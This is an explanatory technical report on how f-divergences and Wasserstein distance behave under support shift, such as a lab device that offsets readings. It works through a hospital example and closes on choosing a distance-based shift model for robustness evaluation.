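# Wasserstein distance and f-divergences under support shift, and the choice of a shift model for robustness evaluation

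## What is a support shift, and how does it differ from a change in frequencies?

In machine learning, a distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data the model receives in use. For example, a hospital may train a diagnostic model on one group of patients and apply it to another, or replace the instrument that supplies the model's inputs. Statisticians measure this difference with a distance or divergence between probability distributions, and two families are widely used. The f-divergences, such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compare how probable each data point is under the two distributions. Wasserstein distance depends on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The two families behave very differently when the new data contain inputs that the old data could not have contained.

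The reference distribution P is the distribution of the training data, or of whatever evaluation set is at hand, and the test distribution Q is the distribution after the shift. A loss is a number that scores one prediction against the right answer. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model is its average loss over a distribution, so under the 0–1 loss the risk is the error rate. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) point out in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* that nobody can compute the true risk of a medical model, because that would take having seen every possible patient. Evaluators instead average the loss over the records they have, which replaces the true distribution with the empirical distribution of the sample. The empirical distribution gives each of the n recorded data points probability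 1/n and everything else probability zero.

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it can produce. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) gives the usual formal definition, in which a point belongs to the support when every neighbourhood of it has positive probability. For ordinary numerical data, the support is the smallest closed set with probability one.

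### Two changes to the same records

For example, a hospital might have four kinds of patient record. In each, the input is an age and one laboratory reading, and the label to predict is the diagnosis. A fixed, crude model flags a patient as ill whenever the reading is above 104.

| Record | Age | Reading | Diagnosis | Share under P | Share after the population ages | Reading on a new device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
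| A | 40 | 90 | healthy | 40% | 10% | 95 |
| B | 50 | 100 | healthy | 30% | 20% | 105 |
| C | 70 | 110 | healthy | 20% | 30% | 115 |
| D | 80 | 120 | ill | 10% | 40% | 125 |

Under P the model errs only on record C, a healthy patient with a reading of 110, so its risk is 20%.

If the population ages, records C and D become more common, and A and B rarer. Every input in the new population already occurred in the old one, with the same diagnosis, and only the shares differ. This is a reweighting, and the density ratio describes it completely. The ratio is each input's probability under Q divided by its probability under P or, for continuous data, one density divided by the other. Here the ratios are 1/4, 2/3, 3/2 and 4. An evaluator who knows them can find the new risk without collecting new records, by multiplying the loss on each old record by its ratio and averaging over P. Record C contributes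 20% × 3/2 = 30%, which is the error rate in the aged population.

A change in frequencies alone can still make a model's predictions worse. Dockès and colleagues trained models on 90,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study, to predict who smokes, and tested them on 9,000 participants. Predictions for older people got worse when the training set came from a younger sample. Weighting the training records by the density ratio helped a linear model but hurt a more flexible one, which had already learned the pattern at all ages, so the weights only added noise.

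Suppose instead that the share of each kind of patient stays the same, but the laboratory buys a device that adds 5 to every reading. The readings are now 95, 105, 115 and 125, none of which occurs under P. The error rate rises to 50% because the readings of the 50-year-olds have crossed the model's threshold. The density ratio doesn't help here, because it is zero on the four old inputs and undefined on the four new ones, where the denominator is zero.

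Laboratories encounter such changes. Analyzers last around ten years, according to *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, and reported concentrations can change from one day to the next after a replacement. *Clustering of patient-derived laboratory data* describes a hospital that began using a different brand of analyzer in May 2025. The new analyzer's readings for the average volume of red blood cells dropped abruptly and stayed low until staff recalibrated it in mid-July. The example closest to the added constant in the table comes from *Analytical Agreement and Diagnostic Performance of a Commercial Point-of-Care Lipid Testing System*, where a portable device's triglyceride readings differed from the laboratory's by a constant, with no detectable proportional error.

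Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) make this distinction in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*. What they call "data corruptions" change the support, through measurement error or malice. Their examples are street noise in speech recognition, rounding errors in finance and adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a model). "Sub-population shifts" change the probabilities but keep the support, as when the demographics of a recommender system's users change. Earlier studies they cite found that models that withstood sub-population shifts still failed under data corruptions, so they propose a stability criterion that covers both.

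The two kinds of shift are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Blanchet and colleagues count spatial shifts in wildlife conservation as sub-population shifts, but a camera in a new forest presumably takes pictures that no earlier camera could have taken. Medical data also mix the two kinds. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms for radiology, of which 81% lost accuracy on external data. Nearly a quarter lost 0.1 or more in AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The suspected causes include scanner hardware and imaging protocols, which can produce new inputs, and patient demographics, which may only change frequencies. These figures don't show how much of the loss comes from each.

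### Absolute continuity

Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P when every set of inputs with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. In a support shift, Q violates this condition by putting probability where P puts none. The new device produces a support shift, but the ageing population satisfies the condition. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) lists two other names for the requirement, positivity in causal inference and support overlap in importance sampling.

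Absolute continuity allows P to contain inputs that Q lacks, but not the reverse. If the hospital stops admitting patients under 60, records A and B disappear and the support shrinks, but every remaining input was already in P, so the density ratio still exists (it is zero for A and B). Absolute continuity is therefore slightly more permissive than the "same support" condition of Blanchet and colleagues.

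Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, sort shifts into four cases: the supports match, the training support is wider, the test support is wider, or the two partly overlap. They show that the reweighted training loss equals the test risk for every classifier in the first two cases and is lower than the test risk in the last two. The proof splits the test risk into the part from inputs the training distribution can produce and the part from all other inputs. Reweighting recovers the first part exactly and omits the second, which is positive because they assume a loss that never reaches zero. Under the 0–1 loss, the second part would be zero if the model made no mistakes on the new inputs.

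The table shows the size of the gap. Suppose the hospital replaces half of its devices, so half of the probability stays on the old records and half moves to the new ones. Reweighting the old records yields an error rate of 10%, half of 20%. The true rate is 35%, half of 20% plus half of 50%. The missing 25 percentage points come entirely from inputs with no old record to reweight. Dockès and colleagues give the same warning about a dataset for predicting heart failure that includes only men, because no choice of weights will give it the sex distribution of the general population.

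Chen and Xia show that when the test support extends beyond the training support, the training distribution does not determine the label probabilities in the new region, so any average that depends on those probabilities is arbitrary. P does not determine the diagnosis of a 50-year-old with a reading of 105. The table's label, "healthy", relies on outside knowledge that the device changed and the patients did not.

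Fang and colleagues use points spread over a two-by-two grid of squares to illustrate what this means for training. The training data covered only the two left squares, the test data covered all four, and one validation point was available in each square. Importance weighting still learned a good classifier in one version of the task but failed completely in another. With no training data on the right, the result there depends on whether the boundary learned on the left happens to extend correctly.

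Whether moving the data creates new inputs depends largely on what counts as an input. Suppose the device adds 10 instead of 5, so the readings become 100, 110, 120 and 130. If the model receives only the reading, the first three values already occurred under P, and only 10% of the probability, at 130, is new. If the model also receives the age, all four inputs are new, since no 40-year-old had a reading of 100 before. And if the readings under P followed a bell curve, which covers the whole number line, adding a constant would create no new readings at all. The density ratio would exist everywhere, and for a model that receives only the reading, the device change would formally be a reweighting. The drop in cell volume at the hospital with the new analyzer was probably close to this for that measurement alone, because most of the lowered values had already occurred in other patients. A shift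 is more likely to move records outside the support when they have many features that depend tightly on one another.

Comparing supports can also miss a violation of absolute continuity. Suppose readings under P vary continuously between 80 and 130, and a new device rounds them to whole numbers. Every rounded reading lies inside the old support, so the support has not grown. But P gives the set of whole numbers probability zero, and Q, the distribution of the rounded readings, gives it probability one. There is therefore no density ratio, because absolute continuity is the exact condition for one to exist. Comparing supports is a convenient approximation to that condition.

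Something similar happens whenever P is an empirical distribution. Two samples of a thousand patients from the same hospital, with finely measured readings, will have almost no identical records. Almost every input in the second sample will therefore fall outside the support of the first sample's empirical distribution, even though the population has not changed. One therefore has to know whether P is the distribution of the population or of the sample. Fang and colleagues also warn that the standard two-sample tests, which detect that two distributions differ, are poor at showing whether their supports differ.

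### Why an evaluation needs a distance

An evaluator seldom knows Q in advance, but can state which test distributions count as possible and ask how badly the model could do on any of them. That set of distributions is the shift model. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) uses the term "ambiguity set", which is standard in operations research. The worst-case risk of a fixed model is its highest risk over the set.

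Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, uses the same quantity to measure how well a model generalizes. He also considers averaging over the possible test distributions according to how likely each one is. He objects that prior knowledge rarely comes in the form of such probabilities, and that the calculation is often intractable even when it does. He acknowledges that using the worst case also has a drawback, since two models that tie on the hardest distribution receive the same score even if one is clearly worse on an easy one.

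Without some limit on the set of distributions, the worst-case risk is nearly useless. Kuhn and colleagues note that if the set includes every distribution over the possible inputs, the worst-case risk is the loss on the worst input. In the table, a Q that puts all of its probability on record C gives an error rate of 100%, even without any new device. A model that makes one mistake would therefore score the same as a model that is always wrong. Arjovsky similarly argues that generalization is futile if the test data may be unrelated to the training data.

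One could set the limit by fixing a few summary figures, such as the mean and variance of the readings, as much early work in distributionally robust optimization did. But according to Kuhn and colleagues, very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, so the set always includes some that ample historical data would rule out. A distance gives a limit that the evaluator can adjust. The shift model becomes a ball containing all distributions within a stated distance, the radius, of P. At radius zero the ball contains only P (for any distance that is zero only between identical distributions), and a larger radius includes more distributions. The evaluator can then make a specific robustness claim, for example that the error rate stays below 30% for every Q in the ball, but the claim doesn't cover any Q outside it.

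The choice of distance determines which distributions those are. A distance based on density ratios can compare the aged population with P record by record, but it needs a rule for dividing by zero when P assigns zero density to the new device's readings. A distance based on movement handles the new device easily, since every reading has moved by 5, but it also treats the ageing of the population as movement, as though 40-year-olds had turned into 80-year-olds. When a test distribution contains inputs that the reference distribution rules out, what does each kind of distance still measure, and which should define the shift model in a robustness evaluation?

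## Why do some f-divergences become infinite when new inputs appear?

An f-divergence averages a function f of the density ratio q/p. On a new device's readings p is zero, so the definition needs a separate term for them. The standard term is infinite for KL divergence but finite for total variation and several other f-divergences.

### The general definition

The function f has to be convex, so its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. It also has to satisfy f(1) = 0, so that an input with the same probability under P and Q adds nothing. Imre Csiszár introduced the family in the 1960s, and Butucea, Delmas and colleagues (2026), in *Csiszár indices and interpolating copulas*, give a form that works for any two distributions. With the test distribution first, it is

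D(Q‖P) = ∫ p · f(q/p) + f′(∞) · Q(p = 0)

The integral covers only the inputs with p > 0, and Q(p = 0) is the probability of all other inputs under Q. The factor f′(∞), called the growth limit, is the limit of f(t)/t as t becomes large.

The last term comes from treating a new input as the limiting case of a very rare one. Suppose P gives an input a tiny probability ε and Q gives it probability q. The input then contributes ε · f(q/ε) to the average. If t = q/ε, this equals q · f(t)/t. As ε shrinks to zero, t grows without bound and the contribution approaches q · f′(∞). The growth limit f′(∞) is therefore the amount added to the divergence per unit of probability that Q gives to new inputs.

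Without this term, the formula can give wrong results. The usual function for KL is f(t) = t ln t. If the hospital replaces half of its devices, the ratio is 1/2 on every old record, and the integral alone is ½ ln ½, or about −0.35, although a divergence should never be negative. If the hospital replaces all of its devices, the integral is zero, the same value as when nothing has changed.

If f′(∞) is infinite, any positive probability on new inputs makes the divergence infinite. The integral in the formula can't offset this, because a convex function stays above some straight line, so its average can't be minus infinity. If f′(∞) is finite, new inputs add at most f′(∞).

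Inputs that disappear also add to the divergence. Their ratio is zero, so they contribute f(0) times their probability under P. *Hockey stick f-divergences* (2026) splits an f-divergence into three terms, one each for the inputs that both distributions can produce, those that disappear and those that are new. When P and Q have no inputs in common, every input from P disappears and every input from Q is new, so the divergence is f(0) + f′(∞).

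No pair of distributions can have a divergence above f(0) + f′(∞). Convexity implies f(t) ≤ f(0) + t · f′(∞) for every t. Averaging both sides over P shows that the integral is at most f(0) plus f′(∞) times the probability Q assigns to old inputs. Adding the term for new inputs gives a bound of f(0) + f′(∞) on the total. Butucea and colleagues add that, when this maximum is finite and positive, only distributions with no overlap reach it. Strictly, "no overlap" means that some set has probability one under Q and zero under P, so the device that rounds readings to whole numbers also produces the maximum.

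### Prices for new and vanished inputs

Adding c(t − 1) to f leaves the divergence unchanged but subtracts c from f(0) and adds c to f′(∞). The table therefore uses nonnegative versions of f. Logarithms are natural.

| Divergence | f(t) | f(0), price of vanished inputs | f′(∞), price of new inputs | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(Q‖P) | t ln t − t + 1 | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Reverse KL, or KL(P‖Q) | −ln t + t − 1 | ∞ | 1 | ∞ |
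| Pearson chi-square | (t − 1)² | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Total variation | ½ ∣t − 1∣ | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Squared Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Jensen–Shannon | t ln(2t/(t+1)) + ln(2/(t+1)) | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event, so it can't exceed 1. Jensen–Shannon is the KL divergence of P from an equal mixture of P and Q, plus the KL divergence of Q from the same mixture. The mixture can produce every input that either distribution can, so neither term becomes infinite. Many authors halve the Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon formulas, which halves their maxima.

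The Cressie–Read divergences, which Kuhn and colleagues include in their survey, form a continuous range between reverse KL and KL, indexed by a parameter β between 0 and 1. Each unit of probability on new inputs adds 1/(1 − β) to the divergence, and each unit lost from vanished inputs adds 1/β. At β = ½ both amounts are 2, and the divergence is twice the squared Hellinger distance. At β = 0.99 the amount for new inputs is 100, and it goes to infinity as β approaches 1 and the divergence approaches KL.

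Swapping P and Q swaps the penalties for new and vanished inputs, so an asymmetric divergence can be infinite in one direction and finite in the other. If the hospital replaces half of its devices, KL(Q‖P) is infinite because half of the readings are new, but KL(P‖Q) is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the hospital instead stops admitting patients under 60, 70% of the old probability vanishes and nothing new appears. Then KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2, and KL(P‖Q) is infinite. Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the two, is infinite in both cases.

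### One per cent of new inputs

Suppose Q is 99% P and 1% a single input that P can't produce. The ratio of Q's probability to P's is 0.99 on every input P can produce. KL(Q‖P) is infinite because of the new input. KL(P‖Q) is an average over P, which gives the new input no weight, so it equals ln(1/0.99), about 0.01. Total variation is half the sum of the 1% probability the old inputs lost and the 1% the new input gained, which is 0.01.

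The table below compares this case with one in which P gives the input a probability of one in a million and Q still gives it 1%.

| Divergence | Input impossible under P | Input has probability one in a million under P |
|---|---|---|
| KL(Q‖P) | infinite | 0.082 |
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.0101 | 0.0100 |
| Pearson chi-square | infinite | 100 |
| Total variation | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.0100 | 0.0098 |
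| Jensen–Shannon | 0.0070 | 0.0069 |

The four divergences with a finite growth limit hardly change between the columns. KL(Q‖P) drops from infinity to a rather small number. It rises slowly as the input becomes rarer, reaching only 0.22 at a probability of one in a trillion. Pearson chi-square rises much faster, to 100 million, because it squares the ratio.

An infinite KL therefore does not show how much of Q is new. KL is infinite whether one record in a billion is new or all the devices have changed. Whether KL is infinite can also depend on a modelling choice that has little to do with the shift. Adding 5 to the four readings in the hospital's table makes KL infinite. But if we model the readings as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, adding 5 gives a KL of 0.125, because the original curve already covers every possible reading.

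### Do f-divergences require absolute continuity?

KL(Q‖P) and Pearson chi-square become infinite under a support shift, and their definitions require Q to be absolutely continuous with respect to P. Neither property holds for all f-divergences, although both are commonly attributed to the whole family.

Arjovsky points out that an attacker's tiny changes can leave adversarial examples and the original inputs with disjoint supports. Total variation is then 1, squared Hellinger 2 and Jensen–Shannon 1.39, which are their maxima. He is therefore right that such a shift is never small by these measures, but wrong that all f-divergences would be arbitrarily large. He is also wrong that a small f-divergence would mean that one distribution's support contains the other's. Suppose P gives one input a probability of 1%, and Q differs from P only in moving all of that 1% to a new input. Each distribution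 can then produce an input the other can't, yet total variation is 0.01.

*3D-Learning* (Wen, Fan and Yang, 2026), a more recent paper, is about training models whose predictions feed into decisions, such as how much computing power to reserve for a language-model service. It states that φ-divergences (another name for f-divergences) require absolute continuity by definition, and that this limits robustness under support shift. Its alternative uses a diffusion model, a neural network that generates samples by removing noise step by step. Limiting the network's training loss also limits KL(P‖Q), up to a constant, where Q is the distribution the network generates. The paper notes that this direction of KL allows Q to have a broader support than P. But KL(P‖Q) is itself an f-divergence, with a growth limit of 1, so the paper's own method is a counterexample to its claim that f-divergences require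 absolute continuity.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) also attributes the requirement to the definition. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) states that sets based on φ-divergences contain only distributions with the same support as the original one. That claim is too strong even for KL(Q‖P), which can stay finite when Q drops some of P's inputs, as when the hospital stops admitting younger patients.

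The mistake probably comes from a shorter definition, which uses only the integral when Q is absolutely continuous and sets the divergence to infinity otherwise. Kuhn and colleagues call this form more common but less general, and derive it only for the case where the growth limit is infinite. They also describe "restricted" sets of test distributions, which require absolute continuity as a separate condition, whatever the divergence. Ben-Tal and colleagues introduced these sets in 2013, and much of the literature uses them. A restricted total variation set excludes new inputs only because of this added condition.

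If f′(∞) is infinite, a finite D(Q‖P) guarantees that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. If f(0) is infinite, it guarantees that P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q. If f′(∞) and f(0) are both finite, the divergence is always finite, so a finite value guarantees neither. These are the survey's conditions in this report's notation.

When f′(∞) is infinite, absolute continuity is necessary but not sufficient for a finite divergence. The survey slightly overstates the condition by treating it as sufficient. Suppose P and Q are normal distributions with the same mean, and Q has twice the variance of P. Both have positive density everywhere, and KL(Q‖P) is about 0.15, but Pearson chi-square is infinite because the squared density ratio grows too fast in the tails. KL(Q‖P) is also infinite if Q is a Cauchy distribution, which has even heavier tails. So an infinite value doesn't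 prove that there are new inputs.

Other recent papers get this right. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that the growth limit need not be infinite, and that dropping this assumption only requires more notation. In *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, Li (2026) observes that the general definition allows distributions that are not absolutely continuous when the growth limit is finite. Li also finds a statistical reason to prefer that definition. With a finite growth limit, the restricted version treats an input of probability one in a billion quite differently from an impossible one, even though we can't distinguish the two with any reasonable number of samples. As a result, a fixed sample size that is enough to estimate the worst-case risk for every P exists under the general definition but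 not under the restricted one.

### A second explanation, through test functions

A formula that Donsker and Varadhan published in 1983 explains the infinity without dividing by zero. It uses test functions g, each of which assigns a score to every input:

KL(Q‖P) = the supremum over g of [average of g under Q − ln(average of e^g under P)]

The supremum is the smallest number that the expression cannot exceed for any bounded function g. High scores on inputs that are more common under Q increase the first average. If P can also produce those inputs, the scores increase the second average exponentially, which limits how high the scores can usefully be.

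There is no such limit on new inputs. In the 1% example, let g be zero on everything P can produce and M on the new input. The average of g under Q is 0.01 × M. Under P, e^g is always 1, so the logarithm of its average is zero. KL is therefore at least 0.01 × M for every M, which makes it infinite.

If P gives the input a probability of one in a million, there is again a trade-off, because a score of M adds roughly e^M divided by a million to the second average. The best M is about 9.2, which gives 0.082, the same value as in the table.

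Total variation has a similar formula, which Kuhn and colleagues also derive. It is the largest difference between the average of g under Q and its average under P when g must stay between 0 and 1. The same test function can now reach at most M = 1, which gives 0.01.

The growth limit plays the same part for every f-divergence. The general formula is

D(Q‖P) = the supremum over g of [average of g under Q − average of h(g) under P]

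where h(y) is the supremum of yt − f(t) over all t ≥ 0, and g may take only values at which h is finite. If y is greater than f′(∞), then yt − f(t) grows without limit as t increases, so h(y) is infinite and the formula excludes that score. The scores therefore can't exceed f′(∞). KL and Pearson chi-square have no upper limit on the scores, while for reverse KL and squared Hellinger the limit is 1. For total variation this version of the formula allows scores from −½ to ½, which is equivalent to the range from 0 to 1, since adding a constant to every score changes nothing.

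### Why f-divergences ignore distance

None of these formulas contains a distance between inputs. The ratio q/p compares the two distributions at one input at a time, so it doesn't matter how far a new input is from the old ones. Total variation is 1 whether the new device adds 0.001, 5 or 500 to each of the four readings, and the other divergences in the first table are also at their maxima in all three cases.

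When P is a normal distribution, KL increases with the size of the constant added to each reading, but only because the two distributions overlap less. The increase depends on the standard deviation of P. The same shift of 5 gives a KL of 0.125 when the standard deviation is 10, and 12.5 when it is 1.

For the same reason, an f-divergence stays the same under any invertible relabelling of the inputs, as long as the relabelling applies to both P and Q. Butucea and colleagues prove this under very general conditions. The hospital could convert every reading to another unit, or replace each one with an arbitrary code number, and every f-divergence between its old and new data would keep its value. (The device change is not a relabelling in this sense, since it alters only Q.)

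A transformation that can't be undone may lower an f-divergence but never raise it. For the device that adds 10 to every reading, dropping the patient's age from the inputs lowers total variation from 1 to 0.4. KL(Q‖P) remains infinite because the reading of 130 is still new, and KL(P‖Q) is also infinite because the old reading of 90 no longer occurs.

f-divergences don't depend on how inputs are labelled, which is useful when the inputs are categories with no natural distance between them, such as blood groups. For laboratory readings, however, they don't account for 105 being much closer to 100 than 600 is. Distinguishing a small calibration error from a large one requires a measure that depends on the distance between readings, such as Wasserstein distance.

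## Why does Wasserstein distance stay finite, and when can it still be large or infinite?

Wasserstein distance is defined without dividing one probability by another, so an input that P can't produce needs no special rule. Such an input adds to the distance according to how far it lies from the inputs P can produce.

### Couplings and ground cost

In 1781 Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of the same volume at the lowest cost. His version requires all the sand at one place to go to a single destination, which is not always possible. In a simple example from *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024), all the sand lies at 0, and the ditch needs half of it at −1 and half at 1. Leonid Kantorovich solved this problem in 1942 by allowing the sand at one place to be split between destinations.

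A coupling is a plan of this kind for probability. It specifies how much probability goes from each input x under P to each input y under Q. The amounts leaving x add up to the probability of x under P, and the amounts arriving at y add up to the probability of y under Q. The ground cost is the price of moving one unit of probability from x to y. For Wasserstein distance, this price is a distance d(x, y) between inputs, raised to a power p of at least 1:

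W_p(P, Q) = (minimum over couplings of the average of d(x, y)^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1, W_p is the least average distance moved, also called the earth mover's distance. A higher p gives long moves more weight, and W_p never decreases as p rises.

In the hospital example, suppose the model receives only the reading, and d is the difference between two readings. One coupling for the new device moves every reading up by 5, so its average distance is 5. Another pairs old and new readings at random, and its average distance is 12.3. No coupling can have an average distance below 5, because the mean reading rises from 100 to 105 and the average move can't be smaller than the change in the mean. *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (2022) proves that, for every p, W_p is at least the distance between the means, with equality when Q is P shifted by a constant. W_p is therefore exactly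 5 for the device change.

When the population ages, W_1 is 10, even though no patient's reading changes, because probability has to move from the low readings to the high ones. W_1 for the new device is 5, or 2.5 if the hospital replaces only half of its devices.

W_1 is a lower bound on the average distance the data moved, because the optimal coupling may differ from what actually happened. Suppose a fault makes the device print 100 whenever the reading is 90, and 90 whenever it is 100. The fault moves 70% of the readings by 10, an average of 7 across all readings. But it changes the distribution only by swapping the shares of the two readings, 40% and 30%, so W_1 is just 1.

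*Decision-Focused Optimal Transport* (Liu and Liu, 2026) illustrates the same ambiguity with bone density measurements from one group of patients aged 40 and another aged 50. The measurements are compatible with small changes in every patient, large changes, or no relation between a patient's earlier and later values. Wasserstein distance is calculated as if the changes were as small as possible. Liu and Liu found that this assumption came closest to the truth in data on Parkinson's disease, but the two distributions alone aren't enough to confirm it.

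### Why new inputs don't make the distance infinite

W_p is a minimum over couplings, so any single coupling gives an upper bound. If a change moves each input by at most ε, we can pair every input with its changed version. Then d(x, y)^p is at most ε^p for every pair, so its average is also at most ε^p, and taking the p-th root gives W_p ≤ ε. This bound holds whether or not the supports overlap. For the device that rounds readings to whole numbers, W_p is at most 0.5, while total variation is 1, its maximum.

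W_p can also be bounded when nobody knows how the data changed. Chewi and colleagues note that pairing the inputs of P and Q independently always gives a valid coupling. If no two possible inputs are more than D apart, no coupling can move probability farther than D, so W_p ≤ D. For readings between 0 and 1,000, W_p can't exceed 1,000. A better coupling leaves in place all the probability that P and Q have in common. The amount it moves is the total variation between them, so W_1 is at most D times the total variation.

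In *Optimal Transport PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Beck, Ochs and Fadili (2026) plotted KL divergence and Wasserstein distance between a distribution on the interval from −2 to 2 and others that put a growing fraction of their probability outside it. KL was infinite as soon as the fraction exceeded zero, while Wasserstein distance increased smoothly from its starting value.

A finite bound can still be large. A 64 by 64 colour image consists of 12,288 numbers. If each number lies between 0 and 1, the Euclidean distance between a black image and a white one is √12,288, or about 111. This is the largest possible W_p between two distributions of such images, and it increases with resolution.

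### When the distance is infinite

If inputs can be arbitrarily far apart, there is no maximum distance D, and W_p can be infinite. The usual way to prevent this is to require both distributions to have a finite p-th moment, meaning that the average of d(x, x₀)^p is finite for some fixed point x₀. One can then move all of P to x₀ and from there to Q. The Wasserstein distance for each step is finite, and by the triangle inequality, W_p(P, Q) is at most their sum.

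The standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, fails the condition even for p = 1. The only coupling between it and a distribution that puts all its probability at 0 moves every value to 0, so W_1 is the average absolute value of a Cauchy variable. Values between −R and R contribute ln(1 + R²)/π to that average, which is 4.4 for R = 1,000 and 8.8 for R = 1,000,000. This contribution grows without bound as R increases, so W_1 is infinite.

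An f-divergence can be finite when the Wasserstein distance is infinite. If P is a Cauchy distribution and Q is a standard normal, KL(Q‖P) is about 0.26 but W_1 is infinite. Pinto and Birmpa (2026) warn in *Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling* that W_1 and related metrics may have trouble with heavy tails. Finite moments are sufficient for a finite Wasserstein distance, but not necessary. For example, adding 5 to every value of a Cauchy distribution moves each point by 5, so W_p between the original and shifted distributions is at most 5.

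Wasserstein distance can't be infinite for laboratory readings or pixels, because their values have limits. But it has no fixed ceiling of its own, which matters more in practice. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) compares a distribution concentrated at 0 with one concentrated at 10, which gives a W_1 of 10. Moving the second distribution to 1,000 raises W_1 to 1,000, while total variation remains 1. It is therefore misleading to call Wasserstein distance "bounded" without saying what limits the inputs.

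### Duality: a limit on slope

W_1 has a formula in terms of test functions, as KL and total variation do. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality gives it as

W_1(P, Q) = the supremum over g of [average of g under Q − average of g under P]

where g(x) and g(y) may differ by at most d(x, y) for any two inputs. On a number line, this means that the slope of g stays between −1 and 1. Such functions are called 1-Lipschitz.

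One part of the theorem is easy to prove. For any coupling, the difference between the two averages of g equals the average of g(y) − g(x) over the paired inputs, which can't exceed the average of d(x, y). So every test function gives a lower bound on W_1, and every coupling gives an upper bound. It is harder to prove that the best lower bound equals the best upper bound. For the new device, taking the reading itself as g gives a lower bound of 105 − 100 = 5, which matches the upper bound from moving every reading by 5.

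KL places no limit on the scores that the test function g can give to new inputs, and total variation limits how high those scores can be. W_1 limits only how quickly the scores can change from one input to another. Pinto and Birmpa point out that this limit prevents g from giving unrelated scores to neighbouring points, even when the two supports are disjoint.

Suppose again that Q is 99% P and 1% a single new input. A test function can score the new input above an old input by at most the distance between them, and the best test function reaches this limit for every old input. W_1 is therefore 0.01 times the average distance from the old inputs to the new one. In the hospital example, it is 0.084 if the new reading is 101 and 5 if the new reading is 600. KL(Q‖P) and total variation are each the same in both cases.

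Chewi and colleagues explain that, by duality, W_1 ≤ ε exactly when the average of every 1-Lipschitz function differs by at most ε between P and Q. For p above 1, the dual formula uses a pair of functions, so only W_1 can be described simply by a limit on the slope of one function.

### The same shift at different widths

Let P be a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and let Q be the same distribution shifted by 0.1. KL equals 0.1²/(2σ²), and W_p equals 0.1 for every p and every σ.

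| Standard deviation σ | KL | Total variation | W_p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.9999994 | 0.1 |
| 0 (two single points) | infinite | 1 | 0.1 |

KL and total variation depend on the shift relative to σ, so they are useful for judging how easily one could tell the distributions apart. At σ = 1, someone who sees one value and guesses whether it came from P or Q can be right at most 52% of the time. At σ = 0.01, the best guess is almost always right. W_p is the same in both cases because it measures the size of the shift in the units of the input, not how easy the shift is to detect.

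Doubling the shift doubles W_p and quadruples KL. Beck and colleagues tested how this affects PAC-Bayes bounds, which are guarantees on the error of a model drawn at random from a distribution over models. The guarantee gets weaker as that distribution moves away from one chosen in advance. Here P and Q are distributions over models, but the formulas are the same. For a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 5s, they moved a normal distribution from its starting point towards the trained solution. The KL bound was tighter for small moves, and the transport bounds were tighter from about 80% of the way onwards. They conclude that optimal transport "does not uniformly dominate KL". The crossing point also depends on the constants in the bounds, so it is weak evidence about which distance suits a robustness evaluation.

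### Parallel lines and missing gradients

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives the best-known example of a shift that leaves no overlap. P is uniform on a vertical line segment of length 1 in the plane, and Q is uniform on the same segment moved sideways by θ. The segments are disjoint unless θ is zero.

| Measure | θ = 0 | Any other θ |
|---|---|---|
| KL, in either direction | 0 | infinite |
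| Total variation | 0 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon, halved version | 0 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| W_1 | 0 | ∣θ∣ |

(The paper's printed formula for Jensen–Shannon omits the factor of ½ and would give 1.39.) Moving every point straight across takes it a distance of |θ|, so W_1 is at most |θ|. The horizontal coordinate, with its sign reversed if θ is negative, is a valid test function whose average rises by |θ|, so W_1 is at least |θ|. As the gap closes, W_1 falls steadily to zero, while the other measures stay at their maxima until the segments coincide.

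This matters for training. Suppose θ is a parameter of a model that generates data, and training should bring Q closer to P. Training adjusts θ using a gradient, the rate at which a quantity changes with θ. Changing θ from 3 to 2.9 lowers W_1 from 3 to 2.9, so the gradient of W_1 shows that θ should decrease. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon stay the same, so their gradients are zero and give no direction. KL is infinite at both values and has no gradient.

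The problem occurs when a measure is at its maximum or infinite, so it doesn't affect some f-divergences even when two distributions are far apart. In the normal example with σ = 0.01, the distributions barely overlap, and the gradient of total variation with respect to the shift is only about 0.00015. But KL is finite there, and its gradient is 1,000, compared with 1 for W_1.

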